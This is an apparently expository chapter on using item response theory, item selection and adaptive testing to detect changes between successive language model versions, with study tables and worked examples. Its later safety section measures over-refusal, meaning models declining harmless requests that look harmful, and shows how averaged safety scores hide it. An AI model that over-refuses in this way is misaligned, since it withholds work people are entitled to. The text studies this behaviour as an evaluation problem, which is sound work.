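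Both measures depend on the fitted curves. Choosing items by Fisher information optimizes precision about the modeled trait, under the fitted model. An item with near-zero discrimination has near-zero information, even if it would reveal a change in formatting or tone. A panel chosen this way may therefore miss a change that leaves θ the same.

### Rules for choosing a fixed panel

The simplest rule is to add up each item's information over the abilities of past models and take the items with the highest totals. This rule can waste items. If most past models have abilities near zero, the top items will all have difficulties near zero, and the panel will measure average models very precisely and the others badly.

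The items with the highest average information do not always give the lowest average standard error. *Optimized questionnaire item selection for tracking the progression of motor symptoms* (Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller, 2026) shows this with seven items of equal discrimination. Five have difficulties between −0.2 and 0.2, one is at −2 and one is at 2. For test takers whose abilities follow a standard normal distribution, the five central items have an average total information of 4.07. Replacing two of them with the outer items lowers this to 2.87, but it also lowers the average standard error from 0.77 to 0.64. This happens because the standard error is one over the square root of the information, so extra information reduces it most at abilities where the test has little information.

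A better rule is to minimize the standard errors directly. The greedy version starts with an empty panel and keeps adding the item that most reduces the sum of standard errors over the past models. Sigfrid and colleagues instead start with a full panel and try to improve it by exchange:

1. Choose any *k* items.
2. For each place in the panel, try every unused item and keep whichever one gives the lowest average standard error.
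3. Repeat until no swap helps, then start again from other random panels to check that the result is not merely a local optimum.

They applied these methods to a 34-item questionnaire on the motor symptoms of Parkinson's disease, using data from repeated visits by 4,283 people. With five items, ranking by total information reduced the average standard error by 14 percent compared with random selection, and the exchange method reduced it by 26 percent. Choosing the best items for each person could reduce it by up to 34 percent, but that figure assumes the person's true severity is known in advance. The researchers calculated these gains from the fitted model and did not give anyone the shorter questionnaire, so errors in the model would make the real gains smaller.

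An evaluator can also choose items that are informative across a specified range of abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for the range of existing models to build short fixed safety tests. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use the average information over a range to describe how well a benchmark suits a group such as mid-tier models. For an item of given discrimination, that average is highest when the difficulty is at the midpoint of the range. Maximizing it over a wide range would therefore neglect the edges, as ranking by total information does. An evaluator can avoid this by maximizing the lowest information anywhere in the range, or by choosing a fixed number of items from each band of difficulty.

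For monitoring, the relevant range runs from the old version's ability to the abilities its successor might plausibly have. It doesn't cover all past models, most of which may be much weaker. This range moves as models improve. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a model's training on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very hard at the end.

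Items may also differ in cost. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, found that an average item from one table-reasoning task cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a multiple-choice question about world religions. They divided each item's score by the number of tokens it was expected to use. Predicting results on 112 other tasks to within 7 points then took 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

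### Several abilities and D-optimality

With several abilities, information is a matrix. For an item with loadings α, it is

P(1 − P)αα′

The matrices still add up over items, and the inverse of their sum approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated abilities. To approximate these for the difference between two versions, the evaluator adds the two versions' inverses.

Maximizing total information no longer works. Suppose a panel has 40 items, each of which measures either coding or arithmetic and has an information of 0.5625. The total is 22.5 however the items are divided, even if all 40 measure coding and the panel provides no information about arithmetic.

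*D-optimality* chooses items that maximize the determinant of the summed matrix, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible abilities. In this example, the determinant is the coding total times the arithmetic total. It is 0 for 40 coding items, about 95 for a 30–10 split and about 127 for 20–20. *A-optimality* instead minimizes the sum of the variances. An even split is also better by this criterion here, but the two criteria can lead to different choices. A practical advantage of D-optimality is that its choices do not depend on how the abilities are rotated or scaled, which is partly arbitrary.

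When the evaluator adds one item at a time, D-optimality picks the item with the largest value of

P(1 − P)α′M⁻¹α

where M is the information collected so far. After 30 coding and 10 arithmetic items, another arithmetic item scores three times as high as another coding item. She and Lin used this rule in the multidimensional adaptive test that had the smallest errors on their production agent. They attribute its advantage over the Rasch version to items that measure abilities the earlier questions did not cover well.

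Lee and Li (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing*, study a weighted form of A-optimality that gives most weight to the abilities a test is meant to measure and less to *nuisance* abilities, which also affect the answers. They prove that this rule has the smallest possible weighted error as the test grows long, assuming the item properties are known. Treating an ability as a nuisance is risky in monitoring. If the evaluator gives little weight to instruction following in a coding test, for example, the panel may detect only a large decline in it.

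Krumdick and colleagues preferred *V-optimality*, which minimizes the variance of the predicted results on a target set of items. They expect it to favor items that depend on general abilities, since those help predict results on many tasks. Favoring such items suits score prediction, but a panel for detecting change also needs items that measure narrow abilities.

### A comparison on safety benchmarks

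Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested several of these rules on six safety benchmarks, with results from 29 to 82 models. For each benchmark they repeatedly set aside ten random models, fitted a 2PL to the others and used the fit to choose items. They measured how well the ten models' ranking on the chosen items matched their ranking on the full benchmark. The table gives the average rank correlation over 70 to 100 such splits.

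"Greedy" is the rule that reduces the summed standard errors, and "greedy, balanced" draws equal numbers of items from four difficulty bands. The anchor-point column uses a simplified version of the method described earlier. "Disagreement" selects the items on which past models were most evenly divided between safe and unsafe answers, so it needs no IRT model.

| Benchmark | Items used | Total information | Greedy | Greedy, balanced | Anchor points | Disagreement | Random |
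|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology | 78 of 1,273 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
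| SafetyBench | 68 of 11,435 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Ranking by total information did worse than random selection in five of the seven rows. The greedy rule did at least as well as total information in every row, as expected from the argument about standard errors, but it beat random selection in only three. Balancing by difficulty raised that number to five. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that rules based on IRT are generally more reliable than anchor points or disagreement for small subsets. The table offers little support for this, since the greedy rule did better than anchor points in two rows and worse in five.

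Informed selection helped most on AIR-Bench, where a few items separate models much more sharply than the rest. Even there, random subsets did as well at about 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that random selection did well on HarmBench because the models differed little.

IRT-based selection failed most clearly on SafetyBench. With 19 items, it had a correlation of about 0.71 and random selection 0.46, but with over 3,000 items random selection was far ahead. Random items scored with IRT abilities also reached 0.97, so the scoring method was not the cause. The chosen items evidently ranked the models differently from the full benchmark. One likely reason is that 29 models are too few to estimate the discriminations of more than 11,000 items. The study also fitted its IRT models with py-irt, the package that did poorly in the earlier simulations.

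Spagliardi and colleagues warn that safety may not be a single trait and that the item properties depend on the models used to fit them. Their study is also limited as a guide to monitoring because it ranked ten different models and never compared a model with its successor. They also removed items on which nearly all models agreed, including potential sentinels.

### When the item properties are uncertain

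All these rules treat the estimated difficulties and discriminations as exact. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) drops this assumption for difficulty, using results from 12 models on 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. It starts with a neural network that estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty, discrimination, guessing rate and maximum pass rate. It then places a bell curve of plausible values around each estimated difficulty, keeps the other item properties fixed, and averages the Fisher information over the curve.

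The table shows the share of items with almost no information (below 0.0001) at five points in the range of model abilities.

| Ability | Using the single best estimate | Averaged over uncertain difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 70.2% | 9.3% |
| 25th percentile | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 44.4% | 0.0% |
| 75th percentile | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| Highest | 88.0% | 6.5% |

A simplified example shows why averaging makes such a difference. An item with a = 3 and an estimated difficulty of 0 has an information of about 0.00006 for a version with an ability of 4. If there is a 5 percent chance that the item's difficulty is really 3, its average information is at least 0.02, several hundred times as high. But this higher average partly reflects uncertainty about the item's difficulty, and there is still a 95 percent chance that the item is useless for this version.

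Averaging also changes the choice of items. The rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.28 at the 25th percentile of ability and −0.40 at the 75th, where items that ranked high on one criterion tended to rank low on the other.

Mandujano Reyes then used each criterion to choose between 50 and 1,000 items and checked how well they reproduced the models' ranking on all the items. Averaging did better than using single estimates in eight of ten comparisons and did worse only at 50 items, but neither criterion reliably beat random selection. With 200 items and IRT scoring, the rank agreement (Kendall's τ) was 0.64 for items chosen using single estimates, 0.87 for those chosen using averages and 0.96 for random items. Mandujano Reyes points out that any reasonable subset can easily recover the full ranking because it came from the same fitted model, which explains why random items did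 so well but not why the chosen items did worse.

The study also found that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models had clearly different abilities. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that information adds up across items. Even if the average item had an information of only 0.001, 20,000 items would give a standard error of about 0.22, on a scale where the models' abilities ranged from −7.4 to 6.8. The method probably exaggerates the uncertainty about abilities and may do the same for difficulties, in which case the averaged column of the table is too optimistic.

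Averaging is still a useful safeguard when the next version may be stronger than any model in the response matrix. At the top of the ability range, using the single estimates would rule out 88 percent of the items, even though their difficulties were estimated from only 12 models.

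## Adaptive testing of successive versions

An evaluator who builds a fixed panel has to guess the next version's ability in advance. An *adaptive test* estimates that ability during testing and chooses each item based on the answers so far. Some nursing and medical licensing exams work this way.

### The adaptive loop

1. Start from a provisional ability, usually zero, the average of the calibration models.
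2. Run the unused item that has the most Fisher information at the current estimate.
3. Re-estimate the ability and its standard error from all the answers so far.
4. Repeat until the test reaches a set number of items or the standard error falls below a threshold.

Suppose a bank has one item at every 0.1 units of difficulty, each with a discrimination of 1.5. The evaluator starts with a standard normal prior, so the initial ability estimate is 0 with a standard error of 1. After each answer, the evaluator uses the most probable ability as the new estimate.

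| Step | Item difficulty | Result | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | pass | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.5 | pass | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.9 | fail | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.6 | pass | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.8 | fail | 0.62 | 0.52 |

A well-matched item adds about 0.56 to the total information. A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of 11.1, or about 19 items, and a standard error of 0.1 requires nearly 180 items.

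After five answers, the prior still pulls the estimate about a quarter of the way toward zero, which would also shrink the measured difference between two versions. Maximum likelihood estimation avoids this by using no prior, but it gives no finite estimate until the version has passed at least one item and failed another.

Always choosing the most informative item would give the same few items to every model of similar ability. Test designers limit this repetition because overused items can leak, and because a few items with wrong parameters could distort many results. A common remedy is to pick at random from the five most informative items.

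### Following a model through training

Hofmann and colleagues tested their method, Fluid Benchmarking, on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training and are similar to successive versions. They fitted a two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using results from 102 language models, and then tested six other language models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each. They measured noise by adding up the sizes of all the changes in a model's score from one checkpoint to the next and dividing by the net change over the whole run. A perfectly steady rise gives about 1.

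| Items | Random items, pass rate | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the reduction in noise came from choosing items adaptively rather than from IRT scoring. Published fixed subsets were also noisy. Noise was 30.5 for the 100-item tinyBenchmarks subset and 17.9 for the metabench subset, which averages 143 items, compared with 5.5 for adaptive tests of the same length.

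Training is an unusually favorable case for adaptive testing, because the model goes from near guessing to competence and no small fixed set of items suits both. Successive releases usually differ much less. With a discrimination of 1.5, items matched in difficulty to the old version's ability keep 87 percent of their information for a version half a unit of ability away and 60 percent for one a full unit away. An adaptive test would therefore need at most about 13 percent fewer items than a fixed panel built around the old version in the first case, and 40 percent fewer in the second. Hofmann and colleagues did not test such a panel.

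A flexible test length is useful because the number of items needed can change during training. For one model on HellaSwag, reaching a set precision took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway. Adaptive tests have a problem with models stronger than all those used for calibration. Items that no calibration model passed all get about the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test quickly gives a stronger model these items, which can't distinguish finer levels of ability until someone recalibrates the bank.

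### Stopping at a set precision

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated five benchmarks on 3,467 to 4,680 models each and tested several hundred other models. Their system, ATLAS, uses a three-parameter model, which adds a minimum pass probability for items that weak models sometimes get right. It picks each item at random from the five most informative and stops when the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. The table shows results for a threshold of 0.1. The error in the table is the average gap between the ability estimated from the short test and from the whole bank.

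| Benchmark | Items in bank | Average items used | Error, ATLAS | Error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 |

ATLAS did at least as well as 100 random items while using fewer items. Its advantage was smaller for predicting the pass rate on the whole bank, where using 100 random items gave lower errors on three of the five benchmarks.

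The standard errors that ATLAS reports look too small. If they were about 0.1, the average error would be about 0.08, but on three benchmarks it was around 0.15. Part of the gap arose because Li and colleagues used one estimation method for the adaptive test and another for the whole bank. When both used the same method, the error on HellaSwag fell to 0.087, but it stayed near 0.14 on WinoGrande and GSM8K. Models that reached the 500-item limit before the threshold may explain some of the rest.

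Another likely cause is error in the item parameters. To reach a standard error of 0.1 with 41 items, each item must contribute information of about 2.4, which requires a discrimination above 3 even when the difficulty matches perfectly. An adaptive test selects items with the highest estimated discriminations, and many of those estimates are too high. Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, call this capitalization on chance and explain that treating estimated item parameters as exact makes the standard errors too small. In monitoring, this causes false alarms. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a significance test designed to give 5 percent false alarms will give about 33 percent.

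Item parameters also become less accurate for newer models. When Li and colleagues calibrated ARC on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones, the error at the tightest threshold was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split.

An evaluator can calibrate questions on human data instead of on language models, if suitable data exist. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 38 language models using a confidential bank of 2,815 medical exam questions calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students. They stopped testing at a standard error of 0.3. The tests used 37 questions, about 1.3 percent of the bank, and the resulting estimates correlated at 0.988 with estimates from the full bank.

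Zheng and colleagues propose the method for continuous monitoring, but a high correlation is easy to get when models range from 0.5 billion to more than 120 billion parameters. If two versions are measured with standard errors of 0.3, they must differ by about 1.2 units for the change to be detected 80 percent of the time (2.8 × √(0.3² + 0.3²)). With standard errors of 0.1, they must still differ by about 0.4 units. The largest average change that Xu and Wu measured, 7.3 points, would be only about 0.3 units on items with a discrimination of 1 and pass rates near one half.

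### Continuous scores and the cost of calibration

Many tasks, such as translation and summarization, have graded scores instead of a pass or a fail. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, rescale these to run from 0 to 1 and model each score as normally distributed, with

mean μ = σ(θ − b) and variance kμ(1 − μ)

An item's information is then approximately μ(1 − μ)/k, so less noisy scores (smaller k) are more informative. At k = 0.1, roughly the average in their data, one graded score gives about as much information as ten pass-or-fail answers to a Rasch item of the same difficulty.

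Their method ranks several models at once. It calculates the probability that one model is better than another as

Φ((θ̂₁ − θ̂₂)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Testing continues until the method is 95 percent confident about the order of every neighboring pair or the budget runs out. It reports any undecided pair as a tie. When a pair is undecided, the next item goes to whichever model promises the largest reduction in uncertainty for its price. With only two models, this is a direct comparison of versions.

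Balkır and colleagues calibrated their method on 17 models and used it to rank 4 others, with a budget equivalent to about 20 items per model. Across nine combinations of task and metric, the average rank agreement with the full evaluation (Kendall's τ) was 0.75, compared with 0.71 for a fixed subset of the most discriminating items and 0.62 for random items. Of the orderings the method made with confidence, 99 percent were correct. It classified 94 percent of truly tied pairs as ties, which implies a false alarm rate of about 6 percent, although the rate reached 24 percent on one summarization task. Missed differences were more common. The method classified 51 percent of pairs as tied, compared with 26 percent in the full evaluation.

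To calibrate the items, Balkır and colleagues ran the 17 models on every item at four temperatures, the equivalent of 68 full evaluations. Each later adaptive test uses about 2 percent of the items, so it saves about 98 percent of a full evaluation. The total savings therefore match the evaluations used for calibration after 68/0.98, or about 70, adaptive tests. If calibration used one temperature instead of four, this would take about 17 tests.

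This calculation assumes that the evaluator would otherwise run the full benchmark every time, but the evaluator could also run a random sample. If a random 4 percent of the items worked as well as an adaptive 2 percent, each adaptive test would save only 2 percent of a full run, and it would take 3,400 evaluations to make up for the calibration runs. A team that already has a response matrix would reach a net saving much sooner.

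### When two versions take different items

When each version takes its own adaptive test, the evaluator can compare their estimated abilities but usually can't compare their answers on most items, because only one version took them. Two models tested by ATLAS shared only 11 to 24 percent of their items on average, though successive versions of similar ability would probably share more. The ability comparison then depends on the accuracy of the estimated item parameters. An item that is harder than its recorded difficulty lowers the ability estimate of any version that takes it. If both versions take it, much of the error cancels in the difference between their estimates, but if only one does, the error remains. If the update made some items easier and others harder, the new version's estimate also depends on how many of each its test includes.

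An adaptive test can select different items each time it runs, so the evaluator should measure its false alarm rate by repeating the whole procedure on an unchanged version. Rerunning one list of selected items would miss the variation that comes from selection.

### Adaptive measurement of change

Psychologists face a similar problem when they test a student or patient twice. In 1984, Weiss and Kingsbury proposed giving an adaptive test on each occasion and reporting a change if the two 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap, an approach that became known as *adaptive measurement of change*. *Adaptive measurement of individual change* (Kim-Kang and Weiss, 2008) found in simulations that the method measured change equally well across the whole ability range and better than conventional fixed tests in every condition.

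The overlap rule is stricter than an ordinary 5 percent test. If both standard errors are equal, the rule requires the estimates to differ by 3.92 standard errors, while the ordinary test requires 2.77. This stricter threshold lowers the false alarm rate to about 0.6 percent, but it also causes the rule to miss many real changes.

Finkelman, Weiss and Kim-Kang introduced two more sensitive tests in 2010, which Snodgress (2024), in *Adaptive Profile Difference Analysis with Applications to Personality Assessment*, reviews. Both use a pooled ability estimate θ̂, calculated from the answers on both occasions as if nothing had changed. The first divides the difference between the two estimates by its standard error:

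Z = |θ̂₂ − θ̂₁| / √(1/I₁(θ̂) + 1/I₂(θ̂))

I₁ and I₂ are the total information of the items on each occasion. A Z of at least 1.96 counts as a change. If both tests have information of 11.1, a fall from 0.6 to −0.3 gives Z = 2.12, which counts as a change, while a fall from 0.6 to −0.2 gives Z = 1.89, which does not.

The second is a likelihood-ratio test. It measures how much better two separate abilities explain the answers than one shared ability does:

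λ = 2[ℓ₁(θ̂₁) + ℓ₂(θ̂₂) − ℓ₁(θ̂) − ℓ₂(θ̂)]

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the answers on each occasion, and a value of at least 3.84 counts as a change.

In simulations, both tests kept false alarms close to 5 percent. They detected changes of one unit or more about 90 percent of the time, but changes of half a unit less than half the time. Finkelman and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing items, and Kullback–Leibler information did very slightly better than Fisher information. Letting the test length vary reduced the number of items by about 10 percent for a half-unit change and 40 to 50 percent for larger ones.

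Later researchers extended the tests to more occasions and more traits. In 2017, Phadke found that with three or more occasions, power ranged from 0.7 to 0.8 and the false alarm rate from 5 to 9 percent. The likelihood-ratio test gave the best balance between the two. In 2018, Wang and Weiss tested for change in three traits at once. That version is better suited to language models because it can detect change even when a gain in one ability offsets a loss in another. In *Adaptive Measurement of Change*, Weiss, Wang and colleagues applied the method to hospital patients to shorten their follow-up tests.

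Most of this research assumes that item parameters stay the same between occasions. *Adaptive Measurement of Change in the Context of Item Parameter Drift* (2025) simulated drift in these parameters and found that it changed both false alarm and detection rates. It recommends confirming that there is no drift before using the method. That advice is hard to apply to language models, because an item becoming easier or harder relative to the others may be the change the evaluator wants to find. The most direct way to find such a change is to give both versions the same items.

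### Keeping items in common

The simplest remedy is to give the old version an adaptive test and then replay the same items on the new one. The evaluator can compare the answers item by item and run the replayed items in parallel. This also avoids the regression to the mean that occurs when an evaluator keeps only items that the old version passed. An adaptive test picks each item before seeing the answer to it, so lucky passes are no more likely than unlucky failures to enter the set. However, the items suit the old version's ability and become less informative if the new version is much stronger or weaker.

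A *common core* with an adaptive remainder handles large shifts better. Every version takes the same core items, and the results give a starting estimate of its ability for the adaptive part. If the new version's ability is far from the old one's, the adaptive items measure it more precisely, while the core items still show which answers changed.

The core can also help keep the item bank up to date, provided its items are not chosen by ability. *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration* simulated a method that updates item difficulties as answers come in. When each item measured one of several abilities, the error in the difficulties was 0.19 with random selection and 0.42 to 0.56 with fully adaptive selection. The error stayed below 0.20 when a third of the items were chosen adaptively. Adaptive selection may cause less error with other calibration methods, but these results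 favor a large core and a small adaptive part. A large core also suits monitoring, since only shared items can directly reveal gains and losses that cancel each other out.

### Stopping once the answer is clear

An evaluator who wants to know whether anything changed can stop testing when the difference between versions is clearly larger than noise, or when the confidence interval for the difference contains only changes too small to matter. This doesn't require a precise estimate of each version's ability. A nonsignificant difference alone doesn't rule out a change.

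Ruling out a change takes many more items than confirming a large one. With perfectly matched items of discrimination 1.5, an observed difference of 1.5 units becomes significant after about 6 items per version. Excluding a change of half a unit in either direction takes about 55 items per version, even if the observed difference is zero. Early stopping therefore saves little on the many updates that change nothing.

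Checking after every answer, as the method of Balkır and colleagues does, creates more opportunities for a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced checks, each at the 5 percent level, give an overall false alarm rate of about 19 percent. With five checks, raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors brings the overall rate back to 5 percent.

Another option is *stochastic curtailment*, which ends a test when the remaining items are unlikely to change the decision. *An Adaptation of Stochastic Curtailment to Truncate Wald’s SPRT* (Finkelman, 2003) applied it to exams that classify students as proficient or not. A comparison of model versions could likewise stop once an alarm has become unlikely, though this would show only that the planned test was unlikely to find a change.

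### The cost of running items in sequence

Choosing the items takes little time. ATLAS needed 9 to 76 seconds of computation per model for a whole test. The delay comes from waiting for each answer before choosing the next item, which is one reason She and Lin's team deployed fixed subsets. For short questions, the total wait may be only a few minutes. But 40 agent tasks that take three hours each would need five days in sequence, compared with three hours in parallel.

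Running the items in batches is a reasonable compromise. With four batches of ten, the same test would take 12 hours, and the evaluator would update the ability estimate only three times before the end. For successive versions, even two batches may be enough. The evaluator runs a common core of items in parallel, then uses the results to choose a second set. Repeats add no delay, because the evaluator can run all the repeats of an item at once.

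## Safety behaviors, rare failures and items that every model passes

Developers often sum up a model's safety in one number, such as the share of test prompts it handled safely. That number detects change poorly because it averages behaviors that can move in opposite directions, and because it barely moves when a model that almost never fails begins to fail a little more often.

### Three traits in eight benchmarks

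Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran up to 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. The models ranged from open ones with a billion parameters to commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model answered each item once, at temperature zero, and passed if it gave the answer that the benchmark rewards. On five benchmarks this generally meant refusing a harmful request. On OR-Bench-Hard it meant answering a harmless request that looks harmful, and on TruthfulQA it meant answering truthfully. The eighth, Health-ORSC, tests health requests whose harm depends on context.

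Fitting a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark gave every model eight ability scores. Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden traits that could explain the correlations among many measures, was then applied to the 134 models with complete scores. One trait explained 47 percent of the variance between models in these eight abilities, two explained 69 percent, and three explained 77 percent.

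| Trait | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text similarity, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Text matching |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) and moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

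The names of the traits are interpretations, and "truthfulness" fits awkwardly because its group includes Do-Not-Answer, which consists of harmful requests. Each of the three groups also has its own kind of scoring, as the last column shows, so some of the separation between traits may come from the scoring and not from the models. The number of traits is also uncertain. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted multidimensional models directly to the item results, one criterion favored two traits, and they treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion. The opposition between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is better supported, because language models scored all four benchmarks in that group and the opposition appears even in a fit that allows only one trait.

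### How an average hides opposite changes

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. The table shows a hypothetical old version and two possible successors.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average score | Refusals across all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 70% | 75% | 55% |
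| Stricter | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| More discerning | 90% | 80% | 85% | 55% |

The stricter version refuses 10 points more of both harmful and harmless requests, and its average score does not change. On an unbalanced test, the average can rise. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only one mainly rewards answering harmless ones. An update that raised those five scores by 10 points and lowered that one by 10 would raise the average of all eight by 5 points, even though the model had only become more likely to refuse.

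Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging, so that a high score means a stricter model on every refusal benchmark. This makes the average much easier to estimate from a few items. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the rank correlation between 25 adaptively chosen items and the full average rose from 0.79 to 0.96. For all eight benchmarks, the correlation with 25 random items rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any selection method achieved without the reversal.

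But the reversed average measures how much a model refuses, not how safe it is. It also misses a change, because the more discerning version looks the same as the old one in the table's last column. An evaluator who tracks the two rates separately will notice either change. Separate tracking would be necessary even if the correlations were stronger, because they describe differences between models. They don't show that an update to one model will trade one behavior for the other. An update could just as well improve both or damage only one.

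A safety score also loses sensitivity near its maximum. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95 percent on Anthropic Red Team, which has 1,000 adversarial prompts written by people. If a new version fails ten of those prompts where the old one failed one, its score falls by only 0.9 percentage points. Ability estimates spread such models out, and two models with scores of 95.7 and 99.9 percent were nearly five units apart. But an estimate at the top of the scale depends on very few failures. If the discriminations are about 1, going from one failure to two lowers a model's estimated ability by about 0.7 units. The evaluator will usually learn more from reading the failed answers than from either number, especially since Spagliardi and colleagues had to reduce graded severity judgments to safe or unsafe before estimating ability.

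### Short tests for separate traits

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each of three traits, using under 2 percent of the suite in total. To check the tests, they repeatedly held out a random quarter of the models, calibrated and selected items using the rest, and predicted the held-out models' full scores. They compared the tests with random sets of the same size, drawn in the same proportions from the same benchmarks. Errors are root mean square errors in points.

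| Trait | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 4.7 | 6.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

In an online summary, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe these errors as about 5 percent of a standard deviation. Errors that small would give rank correlations above 0.99, so the figures must be points on the score scale, which means the errors are much larger. If the errors for two versions were independent, the versions would have to differ by about 19 points in refusal strictness (2.8 × √2 × 4.7) for the test to detect the difference 80 percent of the time. The smallest detectable difference is probably lower, because similar versions answering the same 25 items should have similar errors, but the study did not measure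 this.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that separate tests for each benchmark did better than a single pooled test of all eight with the same number of items. Pooling lowered the rank correlation for TruthfulQA from 0.73 to 0.60.

Adaptive tests were most efficient when very short. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random items, at 1 to 3 percent of the cost of the full benchmark. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to between 4 and 21 percent. With 50, random items did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for the average of all eight benchmarks, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed. For that average, it took about 55 random items to match 25 adaptive ones.

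Spagliardi and colleagues found that random selection did as well as IRT-based selection at about 50 items on AIR-Bench, and they suggest that a benchmark may run out of highly discriminating items. They propose checking how unequal the discriminations are before putting effort into item selection. This check was only a rough guide in their data. Selection helped on SimpleSafetyTests, where the discriminations were the most equal of the six benchmarks, but not on HarmBench, where they varied more. Most safety prompts are short and take little compute, so an evaluator who can run 50 or 100 of them per trait may not need IRT to choose them.

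A short test also has the flaws of the benchmark it came from. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the chosen items may become less informative as new models appear, and that matching a benchmark's results is no evidence that the benchmark predicts how a deployed model behaves. For example, a model's refusal of a harmful request in a chat may be weak evidence of how it behaves as an agent with access to a company's files. A version could therefore keep all three trait scores and still behave worse in use.

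### Failures too rare for a panel

Suppose a version fails with probability *q* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the evaluator needs

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and for small *q* the logarithm of 1 − *q* is about −*q*, so the required number of runs is about 3/*q*. Conversely, if *n* runs produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The last column of the table shows what a panel with 1,000 independent runs would achieve.

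| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance of seeing one in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10% |

If a model fails on one request in a thousand, a 25-item test run once has about a 2.5 percent chance of including a failure. At the same rate, a service handling a billion requests would produce about a million failures.

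Drug regulators use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a suspected side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says that the meaning of zero cases depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. Similarly, if the judge grading a language model recognizes only half of the harmful answers, the evaluator needs about 6,000 runs instead of 3,000.

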